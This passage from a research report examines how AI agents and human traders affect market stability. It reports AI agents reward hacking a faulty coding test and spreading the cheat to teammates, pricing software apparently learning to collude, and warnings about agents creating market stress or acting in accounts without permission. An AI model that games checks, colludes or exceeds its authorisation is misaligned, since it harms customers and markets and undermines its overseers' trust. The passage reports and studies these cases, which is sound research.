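| 10 | 62 minutes | 57 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 15 | 71 minutes | 44 minutes | 80 minutes |

People increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, benefiting from the agents' mistake and easing the congestion it caused. With 15 agents stuck on one road, the best average trip five people could achieve was 70 minutes, and they came within about a minute of it. As theory predicts for roads, exploiting a predictable crowd was stabilizing.

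Giving agents different messages also helped. When five of 20 agents read the tip and warning and the other 15 read travel times, trips averaged 65 minutes. They averaged 71 minutes when all the agents read travel times and 95 when all read the tip and warning.

### New capacity that agents left unused

Agents can also waste capacity by being too cautious. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 16 agents each had one job to finish before a deadline. One server could process two jobs per round. A larger server had failed and then recovered enough to process six, but the status report was two rounds old and still showed it as unavailable.

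In one test, 12 agents had unfinished jobs and had so far used only the small server. Under the basic instructions, which didn't explain that the larger server could recover, copies of GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it. An agent had a one in six chance of success on the small server if everyone else chose it too, so the larger server was worth trying if the chance that it had recovered was higher than that.

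Adding a 69-word explanation largely fixed this, but only when the status report also showed clearly how old the information about each server was. Luna then tried the larger server in 58% of choices and Haiku in 99%. With a more compact report, almost no agent tried it.

Evidence of success then caused crowding. Nine agents with unfinished jobs saw a record that the larger server had processed a request, and with four of the five models, they sent nearly every job there. That server finished six jobs while the small one sat idle, but together they could have finished eight. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favored the small server instead and finished fewer than five. The agents gave similar answers to identical inputs, as AI investors with correlated errors do. They weren't copying one another, because they couldn't see one another's choices.

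Telling Luna and Haiku how many others were competing did not reliably help. Giving each agent a different random number, without explaining its purpose, worked better. This raised the number of finished jobs from 6.0 to 7.4 with GPT-6.1 Sol and from 4.9 to 7.4 with Gemini. In a separate test, Sol did worse when all its agents got the same number than when they got none, because they still tended to move together. Haiku ignored the numbers until it received an explicit rule assigning low numbers to one server and the rest to the other.

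Crowding onto one server mattered only when capacity was short. If six jobs remained instead of nine, or if the agents had one more round, the larger server could finish all the jobs by itself.

### Swings in orders along a supply chain

In a supply chain, each agent's orders are the next agent's demand, so one agent's overreaction affects the next. Business schools teach this with the Beer Game, in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide how much to order every week. Deliveries take time, and players who overlook what they have already ordered tend to order too much. The resulting swings in orders usually grow from the retailer to the factory, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

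*Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (Jiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of language models also produce this effect, with order variance rising by 74% to 82% along the chain. The table compares the typical variance of the models' orders with that of people's orders in two earlier studies.

| Players | Median variance of orders | With shared inventory information |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.7 | 11.1 |
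| DeepSeek-R1 | 12.3 | 9.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.1 | 20.7 |
| GPT-5 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| People, first study | 20.5 | 17.6 |
| People, second study | 30.9 | 19.8 |

Customers bought between zero and eight units a week, with every number equally likely. A player who ordered whatever the last customer had ordered would have a variance of about 6.7. Language models' orders varied more than that, but mostly less than people's. The models' greatest advantage was avoiding the huge orders some human teams placed, which raised the average variance among people above 1,000, compared with less than 60 for every kind of model.

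In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) also compared AI agents' costs with those of student teams. Without any special preparation, GPT-5 mini's costs were 33% lower than the students', and Qwen-3 4B's were 77% lower. Earlier models' costs were roughly double the students'.

Average costs were low, but performance was unreliable. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than twice its average. When Long and colleagues repeated the game 30 times with Qwen-3 4B and identical customer demand, orders varied more between runs further up the chain and later in the game. The agents became less consistent as they gained experience within a game because small early differences changed the stocks and unfilled orders they faced later.

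Taking the most common of 100 answers for each order did not help, which suggests the agents lacked a stable way of deciding how much to order. Further training on the costs of the whole chain made them more reliable. A simple spending limit also prevented panic buying, and cut costs by 25% to 41% for three of the models.

Jiang and colleagues found that sharing inventory information reduced the swings with all four models, while Long and colleagues found that it often made the swings worse. An operator would have to test information sharing with the model and instructions it planned to use.

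### Cheating that spreads

An agent on a crowded road can gain by leaving it, but cheating to get a passing grade works just as well after other agents copy it. Agents' own results therefore give them no reason to stop cheating.

Ilami and Heydari (2026), in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, give a general reason to expect bad behavior to spread. They had ten copies of a small model play six games and varied how many of the others' past actions each copy could see. Seeing more tended to help, or made no difference, when what was good for one agent was also good for the group. It tended to hurt when agents could crowd a resource or rely on others to provide a shared benefit.

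*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied such copying directly in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents wrote code for problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test.

Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, and 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams whose members could see one another's earlier work, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Even without an example, a third of agents in teams cheated in the first round when the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

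Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them still cheated. One explanation is that even a rejected cheat shows how to pass a test that cannot be passed without cheating. An accepted cheat also suggests that the behavior is allowed, and agents often gave this as their reason for cheating.

Vaid also planted a single persistent cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbor cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. But on a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the other experiments too, so it is unclear how often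 cheating would start to spread on its own.

Some agents noticed the problem and refused to join in. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for all Claude models, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

Whether an honest agent could stop the others from cheating depended on when and where it spoke up. A warning in the team chat reduced cheating from 64% to 21% when nobody had yet accepted or rejected the cheat. In another experiment, two warnings reduced the number of cheaters from 61 to 2 out of 80. But once the cheat had been accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. A note beside the honest agent's own code, instead of in the chat, made almost no difference.

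## Field evidence: what professional traders did in real bubbles and forced sales

Professional investors are the most capable adaptive agents whose trades economists have studied in detail. They have years of experience and large sums at stake. Unlike participants in forecasting experiments, they can also bet against a price they think is wrong. If skill were enough to stabilize a market, we would expect them to have traded against the great bubbles.

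### Professionals who rode the bubble

In 1720, shares in Britain's South Sea Company rose from about £130 in January to almost £1,000 in the summer, then fell below £200 by the end of the year. In *Riding the South Sea Bubble*, Temin and Voth (2004) studied the daily trades of one investor, the London goldsmith bank Hoare's. They argue that the bank knew a bubble was under way and bought the shares anyway. In an earlier version of the study, they describe this strategy as highly profitable.

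The models of limited arbitrage don't explain the bank's choice well, because neither restrictions on short selling nor nervous clients held it back. Temin and Voth's explanation, which is closer to Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, is that the bank could predict other investors' enthusiasm and had little reason to trade against the bubble until some event led others to sell too. This is only one bank, and a bank that rode the bubble and failed might have left fewer records.

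The technology bubble of the late 1990s provides a larger sample. Brunnermeier and Nagel (2004), in *Hedge Funds and the Technology Bubble*, examined the quarterly shareholdings of 53 hedge fund managers. They chose the managers from lists published before 1998 to avoid selecting those who later did well. They focused on the fifth of Nasdaq stocks with the highest prices relative to sales. These stocks quadrupled in about two years, peaked in March 2000, and lost more than half their gains by the end of that year.

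| Share of portfolio in these stocks | Hedge funds | Whole market |
|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 16% | 14% |
| September 1999 | 29% | 17% |
| March 2000 | 31% | 21% |

Hedge funds had reduced their exposure to these stocks in early 1999. The chief investment officer of George Soros's firm later said the firm had called the end of the bubble too early. The funds bought heavily in the third quarter, just before the stocks almost doubled.

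As a group, the managers did not leave the technology sector before it crashed, but they were better at choosing when to sell individual stocks. On average, they owned 0.54% of a technology company's shares one quarter before its price peaked, 0.40% at the end of the peak quarter, and less after that. Their technology holdings beat similar stocks by about 4.5% per quarter, compared with less than 0.6% for their other holdings. Twelve quarters are too few to rule out luck, but the pattern suggests that the managers knew these stocks were overpriced.

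The funds didn't have to report short positions, so Brunnermeier and Nagel used the funds' returns to check whether they were betting against technology that way. The returns rose and fell with technology stocks too closely for short positions to have canceled out the funds' technology holdings. Even funds that specialized in short selling did not target technology stocks until after July 1999.

Two large firms' experiences show why a manager might hesitate to bet against a bubble. In the third quarter of 1999, Soros's firm raised technology from less than 20% of its stock portfolio to about 60%. Its main fund profited from the final rise and attracted new money. Tiger Management sold almost all of its technology stocks that year. Its clients withdrew about a quarter of one fund's assets in the last three months of 1999, even though Tiger had doubled the notice period for withdrawals to six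 months. In March 2000, just as technology stocks began to fall, Tiger announced that it would liquidate the fund. Soros's fund also lost clients after the crash, but it survived.

### Whether professionals drove the prices

The hedge funds in this sample owned only about 0.3% of the stock market, so Brunnermeier and Nagel draw no conclusions about their effect on prices. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?*, by Griffin, Harris and colleagues, covers all large institutions, including 688 hedge fund firms. The table shows who bought technology shares on net. Most of these shares came from new issues and sales by company insiders.

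| Buyer | January 1997 to March 2000 | The following year |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions, by their own choice | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Individuals, through mutual funds | 19.4% | 14.6% |
| Individuals, directly | 17.0% | 49.0% |

Technology stocks rose more than fivefold in the first period and lost 73% in the second. Daily data show that institutions began selling in early March 2000, while customers of discount brokers bought more.

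Some institutions bought shares they should have known were overpriced. Griffin and colleagues examined six companies that had sold some shares in a subsidiary and planned to give the rest to their own shareholders. At market prices, each parent's remaining stake was worth more than the entire parent, so investors could have obtained the subsidiary's shares more cheaply by buying the parent's. Yet institutions bought 1.5% of the subsidiaries' shares on average, and began to sell only 12 trading days before the mispricing disappeared.

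Griffin and colleagues conclude that institutions drove the boom and the crash. Their evidence is strong on who traded but weaker on who moved the price, because every purchase has a seller and the totals don't show which side was more eager. In a 2005 Stanford Graduate School of Business article, Nagel puts more of the blame on unsophisticated investors, whose numbers made the market predictable enough for hedge funds to ride the bubble. Both may be right, because riding a bubble is profitable only if someone else buys later.

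Trading records can't settle whether skilled traders dampen or amplify instability, because researchers can't rerun 1999 without hedge funds. They can see what skilled traders did and what they earned, but have to infer what the price would have been without them. In a laboratory, experimenters can replace half the traders and compare prices.

Experience seems to have mattered here too. In *Inexperienced Investors and Bubbles*, Greenwood and Nagel found that younger mutual fund managers bought technology stocks as prices rose and sold as prices fell, while older managers did not. Age is a rough measure of experience, but the result fits the laboratory finding that professionals reduce overpricing.

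### Trading around a forced seller

When a mutual fund's clients withdraw money, the fund usually has to sell shares within days. In *Asset Fire Sales (and Purchases) in Equity Markets*, Coval and Stafford (2005) looked for stocks that many such funds sold at the same time between 1980 and 2004. They counted a fire sale when the number of forced sellers, minus the number of funds forced to buy by large inflows, was at least 15% of the mutual funds that owned the stock.

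Stocks sold widely by funds that needed the money fell 10.1% relative to the market in the quarter of the sale and recovered 6.15% over the next year. Widespread selling by funds that didn't need the money also lowered prices, but those prices didn't recover, presumably because the funds had sold for good reasons. This comparison is a reasonable substitute for an experiment, and it suggests that much of the fall in a fire sale comes from the need to sell, and that other investors don't step in quickly enough to prevent it.

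Coval and Stafford also calculated what hypothetical portfolios would have earned by trading in the same direction as the funds before forced sales and purchases, or against the funds afterward. The ranges reflect different adjustments for risk.

| Strategy | Yearly return beyond what its risk would justify |
|---|---|
| Trade against the funds afterward | 5% to 11% |
| The same, but only after more extreme flows | 20% to 32% |
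| Trade ahead of the funds | 13% to 26% |

Trading ahead was therefore more profitable than helping to correct an ordinary fire sale, but not necessarily more profitable than helping in an extreme one. These figures leave out the cost of gathering information, and the returns in the first row could easily be due to chance.

Bargain hunters also can't be sure that a low price is a mistake, a problem the averages don't show. This is because, according to *The Information in Fire Sales*, managers of distressed funds sell more of the stocks with poor prospects instead of a little of everything.

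Barbon, Di Maggio and colleagues (2018), in *Brokers and Order Flow Leakage*, identified about 400 episodes between 1999 and 2014 in which an investment manager sold unusually heavily for at least five days in a row. The manager typically used 29 brokers to hide its intentions, but a broker that handled enough of the orders could work out that a large sale was under way.

The other clients of these brokers were more likely to sell alongside the distressed manager than to buy from it. The brokers' best clients were the most likely to sell, which suggests that brokers passed on the information as a favor. Within ten days, other managers bought back 30% to 42% of the positions they had sold. The best clients gained about 0.25% from these trades, and the distressed manager's trading costs were about 40% higher with brokers that knew of the sale. Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model of predatory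 trading predicts this behavior.

To check whether these managers were all reacting to the same bad news, Barbon and colleagues excluded sales close to earnings announcements, changes in analysts' recommendations and other negative news, and found the same pattern. They also studied a 2003 scandal over illegal trading practices, which led investors to withdraw money from 27 groups of mutual funds. The withdrawals were unrelated to the quality of the stocks those funds held, yet clients of the same brokers again sold the same stocks on the same days.

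### Errors that professionals do correct

Professionals have a better record with smaller, recurring errors. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff published a study of 97 characteristics that academic papers had found to predict stock returns, such as a low price relative to a company's accounting value. If investors trade on these findings, the profits should shrink.

McLean and Pontiff found that returns on published trading strategies were 26% lower after each paper's original data ended but before publication, and 58% lower after publication. A strategy that earned 1% a month in the original data would therefore earn 0.74% at first and 0.42% after publication. The first drop may mean that some of the original findings were partly luck. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop of 32 percentage points to investors who had learned of the strategy. Returns remained higher for stocks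 that were risky or expensive to trade, where correcting a pricing error costs more.

Short sellers also seem to make prices more accurate. Ekkehart Boehmer and Juan Wu (2013) found that stock prices on the New York Stock Exchange reflected public information faster when short sellers were more active. After disappointing earnings, share prices often keep drifting down for weeks, and this drift was smaller in stocks with more short selling. Short sellers choose which stocks to trade, so this is weaker evidence of causation than a controlled experiment would be.

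### August 2007: similar funds selling together

Many of the funds that correct small pricing errors hold similar positions. For several days in August 2007, some of the most successful computer-driven hedge funds lost enormous sums while the rest of the market was fairly calm. *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) reconstructs the episode by simulating a simple strategy of this kind, which each day buys the stocks that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best. This normally steadies prices, because it means buying what others are selling.

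Competition had made the strategy much less profitable. Before trading costs, its average return fell from 1.38% a day in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007. Funds could maintain their returns by borrowing more. To earn as much as in 1998, a fund would have had to increase its positions from twice its capital to nine times. Khandani and Lo simulated the strategy with positions of eight times capital:

| Day in August 2007 | Return | Value of $100 invested before Tuesday |
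|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −4.64% | $95 |
| Wednesday 8 | −11.33% | $85 |
| Thursday 9 | −11.43% | $75 |
| Friday 10 | +23.67% | $93 |

A fund that kept its positions lost about 7% over the four days, while one that sold everything on Thursday evening lost 25%. Many real funds had cut their positions by then.

Khandani and Lo suggest that a large fund or bank sold a portfolio of this kind in a hurry, possibly to cover losses on mortgage investments. Its sales moved prices against every fund with similar positions. Those funds then reached their own loss limits and sold too. Khandani and Lo (2008) later used records of individual trades and found signs that the selling had begun in July, and that traders who normally absorb such sales withdrew starting on August 8.

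They emphasize that this evidence is indirect, since they couldn't see any fund's positions. But the quick recovery on Friday is hard to explain if the losses came from news about the companies. The same simulated strategy showed no sign of stress in August 1998, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. By 2007 far more money was following such strategies, probably with more borrowing.

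As the funds corrected more of the small pricing errors, each remaining error earned them less, which encouraged them to borrow more. McLean and Pontiff found that strategies became more correlated with one another after they were published. Traders who reduce everyday mispricing can therefore make a rare forced sale worse.

### How long the error lasts

Professionals most reliably corrected pricing errors that were cheap to trade against and short-lived. Dyakov and Verbeek (2011) found that price pressure from forced mutual fund sales lasted about a month in the 1990s but only about two weeks in the 2000s. In the largest stocks, prices recovered before a trader using public data could detect the pressure.

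The technology bubble lasted much longer. An investor who shorted the most highly priced technology stocks in January 1998 would have seen them quadruple by March 2000, and would still have been losing money at the end of 2000, after the crash. Few lenders or clients would wait that long, and Tiger's did not.

More patient funding would help with this but would not guarantee a correction. Hoare's Bank faced no pressure from impatient clients and still preferred to buy. Brunnermeier and Nagel point out that the risks of short selling can explain why hedge funds didn't bet against technology stocks, but not why they held so many. An AI trader with unlimited patience could still profit more from riding a bubble than from ending it.

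## Field evidence: deployed algorithms, AI agents and the regulators' reading of them

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. These programs have handled a large share of American trading since the late 2000s, so researchers can examine what they did when prices fell sharply.

### High-frequency traders under stress

On May 6, 2010, when American share prices were already falling, one firm's program began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The main share indexes fell another 5% to 6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

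In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identify the account behind every trade in these futures. Such records are valuable because, as Aldridge found in theory, one can't tell from volatility alone whether traders are resisting price movements or reinforcing them. Kirilenko and colleagues classed 16 of about 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders. During the crash, these traders behaved much as they had on the three days before it, holding contracts only briefly and keeping their total position close to zero.

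A 2010 report by the two American market regulators shows how little selling such traders can absorb. In the 13 minutes before the price hit its low, long-term sellers sold at least 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought. High-frequency traders at first took on about 3,300 contracts, roughly a ninth of that gap, and then sold about 2,000 of them as the price kept falling. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts, many with one another, but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

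So they absorbed a little of the selling and passed the rest on. This steadies a market if other buyers arrive within seconds, as they usually do. On May 6 those buyers didn't arrive in time, and the same behavior added to the downward pressure on prices. The exchange's system then paused trading for five seconds, and the price stopped falling soon after trading resumed. The pause may have given buyers time to arrive, but we can't know what would have happened without it.

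In *High Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*, Jonathan Brogaard and colleagues (2018) studied many more cases, taking the most extreme 0.1% of ten-second price movements in Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009. When one stock moved sharply, high-frequency traders on average traded against the movement, absorbing other traders' orders. But when several stocks moved sharply at the same time, they took more liquidity than they supplied. Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that high-frequency traders caused the movements.

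"Extreme" overstates how rare these movements are. A trading day has 2,340 ten-second intervals, so an average stock would have about two such movements a day. The difference between one stock and several still makes sense. A trader can buy one falling stock at little risk, but buying twenty may bring it to its limit on losses or borrowing. If AI traders had similar limits, they too might steady individual stocks every day but fail to do so when the whole market fell.

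### Pricing software at petrol stations

The German petrol stations mentioned earlier provide the best field evidence on software that sets prices. Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in a station's behavior, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals.

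Stations without a local competitor didn't raise their margins after adopting the software. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted it. If margins had risen only because the software was better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. An early version of the study found that the increase began about a year after both stations adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other, as sellers do in simulations of collusion.

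The evidence is indirect because Assad and colleagues could not inspect the programs. But a regulator looking only for price spirals and crashes would have missed the harm to drivers.

### Language models trading in live markets

In October 2025, the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade cryptocurrency futures, in a contest called Alpha Arena. It lasted a little over two weeks.

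| Model | Return |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | +22% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −57% |
| GPT-5 | −63% |

These models are old by now, and one run each can't separate skill from luck. The contest is more interesting for what it suggests about how similarly models trade. All six received the same market data and instructions, yet they traded quite differently. Nof1 reported that Claude rarely bet on falling prices, that Grok, GPT-5 and Gemini did so more often, and that Qwen took the largest positions.

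Yu, Li and You (2025), in *LiveTradeBench*, also found distinct styles when they had 21 models manage portfolios using live prices for 50 days. This is consistent with the correlation of about 0.48 that Ross and colleagues measured between models' decisions, since models correlated at that level can still differ considerably. But the finding doesn't show how similarly the models would trade in a sell-off. Returns are a poor guide to that, because two models can both lose money in a falling market even if one bought and the other sold too late. A proper test would compare their orders, hour by hour, across many sell-offs.

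Exchange-traded funds that use AI to choose their holdings, an older kind of AI investor, give some reason for concern. The International Monetary Fund's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2024) found that they replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds typically took more than a year. Some of the AI funds traded even more during the market turmoil of March 2020, which the IMF read as a possible sign of herding. But funds can trade heavily without selling together, and there were few AI funds.

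None of these agents was large enough to move a market noticeably. The six accounts in Alpha Arena together held $60,000. Even at 20 times their capital, their positions would have totaled $1.2 million, in a market with tens of billions of dollars of trading on an ordinary day. By contrast, the automated wealth managers in Kohli's simulation had 5% of the market, which for American shares would be trillions of dollars.

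Observing a small agent can therefore show how it responds to a falling price, but not what happens when its own sales push the price down and other agents respond. A strategy that earns money at this scale might also stop working, or start a price spiral, if thousands of firms used it.

### How widely financial firms use agents

In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at the time, as the journalist Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Committee, which looks for threats to the whole British financial system, reached a similar judgment about advanced AI the following spring, but it expected the risks to grow, potentially rapidly (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

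By November 2026, the Committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited, as described in Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). The Bank and another regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, had asked financial firms in a survey how much freedom they gave their agents. Firms could report more than one kind of use:

| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
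|---|---|
| Support decisions that people control | 80% |
| Act within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Act with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Act with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover every kind of work, so an agent in the second row might only sort documents. They also count firms, not money, so the 2% in the last row would understate the risk if one of those firms were a very large trader.

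Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, relied on an industry review in *Agents of change* (2026) when she said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, likewise said in November 2026 that traders did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

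### What officials expect agents to do under stress

The warnings are mostly about what could happen later. Breeden's main concern about trading is that agents might respond alike to the same trigger and amplify volatility in a crisis, especially if their goals drift from those their owners or the public intended. Barr similarly argued in *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (2026) that traders may rely on a few models trained on overlapping data, so a shared flaw or a manipulated input could affect many of them at once.

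Hall raised this concern earlier. His 2024 speech *Monsters in the deep?*, given before language models could trade, was about trading programs built on neural networks. According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he warned that such programs could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good. In a November 2026 speech, *Principals and Agents*, he warned that autonomous agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (reported in Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

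The Committee had described a more deliberate kind of harm in *Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025), in which a model might learn that it makes more money during market stress and then act to make stress more likely. This is close to what Brunnermeier and Pedersen's predatory traders do, and to what Dou and colleagues' planning agents learned in simulations.

The evidence behind these judgments varies a great deal:

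| Judgment | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Few firms give agents broad autonomy | A survey of financial firms |
| Agents may withdraw liquidity when many prices fall together | Trading records of older algorithms |
| Agents may collude | Petrol prices and simulations |
| Similar agents may amplify a fall in prices | Experiments, simulations and forced sales by similar human-run funds |
| Agents may create stress in order to profit from it | Simulations, and the behavior of human predatory traders |

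Data therefore show how agents are used today, but their collective effect has to be inferred from models and from comparisons with other traders. Breeden's speech gives no example of a market crash caused by language-model agents, but this is weak evidence that they are safe, since so few firms let them trade freely.

The Bank has at least begun to test the idea. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes a letter in which the Bank rejected Parliament's charge that it was waiting to see what would happen. In Project Logos, the Bank works with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to simulate markets in which language-model agents manage portfolios. The project aims to find out which design features lead agents to herd.

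Officials do see benefits in AI. The International Monetary Fund accepts in its report that AI could deepen market liquidity and help investors and regulators manage risk. Breeden expects central banks to use agents to spot danger sooner, perhaps by simulating the whole financial system. Barr mentioned better access to financial services and greater efficiency. But Breeden's speech does not address whether agents might stabilize markets by trading against a panic, as Danielsson expects in a mild shock. The high-frequency data give some support for that effect, at least for individual stocks.

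### Limits and kill switches

Breeden's possible safeguards include adding public goals to agents' objectives, which would need enforcement for the same reason as Ouyang and Sui's steadying instructions. Another is a market-wide limit or kill switch, like the circuit breakers that already halt trading. The five-second pause in 2010 is encouraging, but in that case other investors were willing to buy once they had time. A longer halt might not help if every agent was still trying to sell when trading resumed.

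These proposals go further than the Bank's earlier position. Seers noted in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* that the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden now thinks it is unrealistic for a person to check everything an agent does.

### Agents that move bank deposits

Barr's most specific warning was that an agent handling an ordinary bank account could detect signs of trouble at the bank, or a better interest rate elsewhere, and move its owner's money at once. 金融界's *美联储理事Barr称AI智能体或加大未来银行挤兑风险* (2026), a Chinese press report on the speech, describes his fear that runs could unfold within minutes, too fast for banks and regulators to respond.

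Depositors can already run on a bank quickly without AI agents. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion the next day. Most of these customers were companies with large uninsured deposits, which talked to one another and had good reason to leave. With AI agents, households that would otherwise have done nothing could withdraw just as quickly.

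Agents that seek better interest rates may make bank funding less stable even when no bank is in trouble. A household with $10,000 in an account paying 0.5% gives up $350 a year if another bank pays 4%. Many people never get around to moving the money, which gives banks a stable source of funds. An agent that moved it would serve its owner well, but if millions of agents did the same, banks would lose that stability. The Financial Policy Committee says more generally that agents could put pressure on liquidity even when each one works as intended.

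It is uncertain how soon AI agents might cause a bank run. *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* (Crosman, 2026) points to technical hurdles and to the inertia of depositors, who would first have to give an agent control of their accounts. Some British institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. But Barr said that major banks had already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable permission, which is evidence of an authorization problem rather than a run.

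Barr wants technical limits on what agents can do and explicit customer consent for specific actions. Asking a customer to approve each transfer would also bring back some of the delay that agents remove, but it would make agents much less convenient.

Banks will also need to establish which agent started a transaction, for whom, and with what authority. The immediate purpose is to settle liability when something goes wrong. If regulators could see the same information across a whole market, they could also find out which AI agents absorbed selling and which passed it on, as Kirilenko and colleagues did for high-frequency traders.
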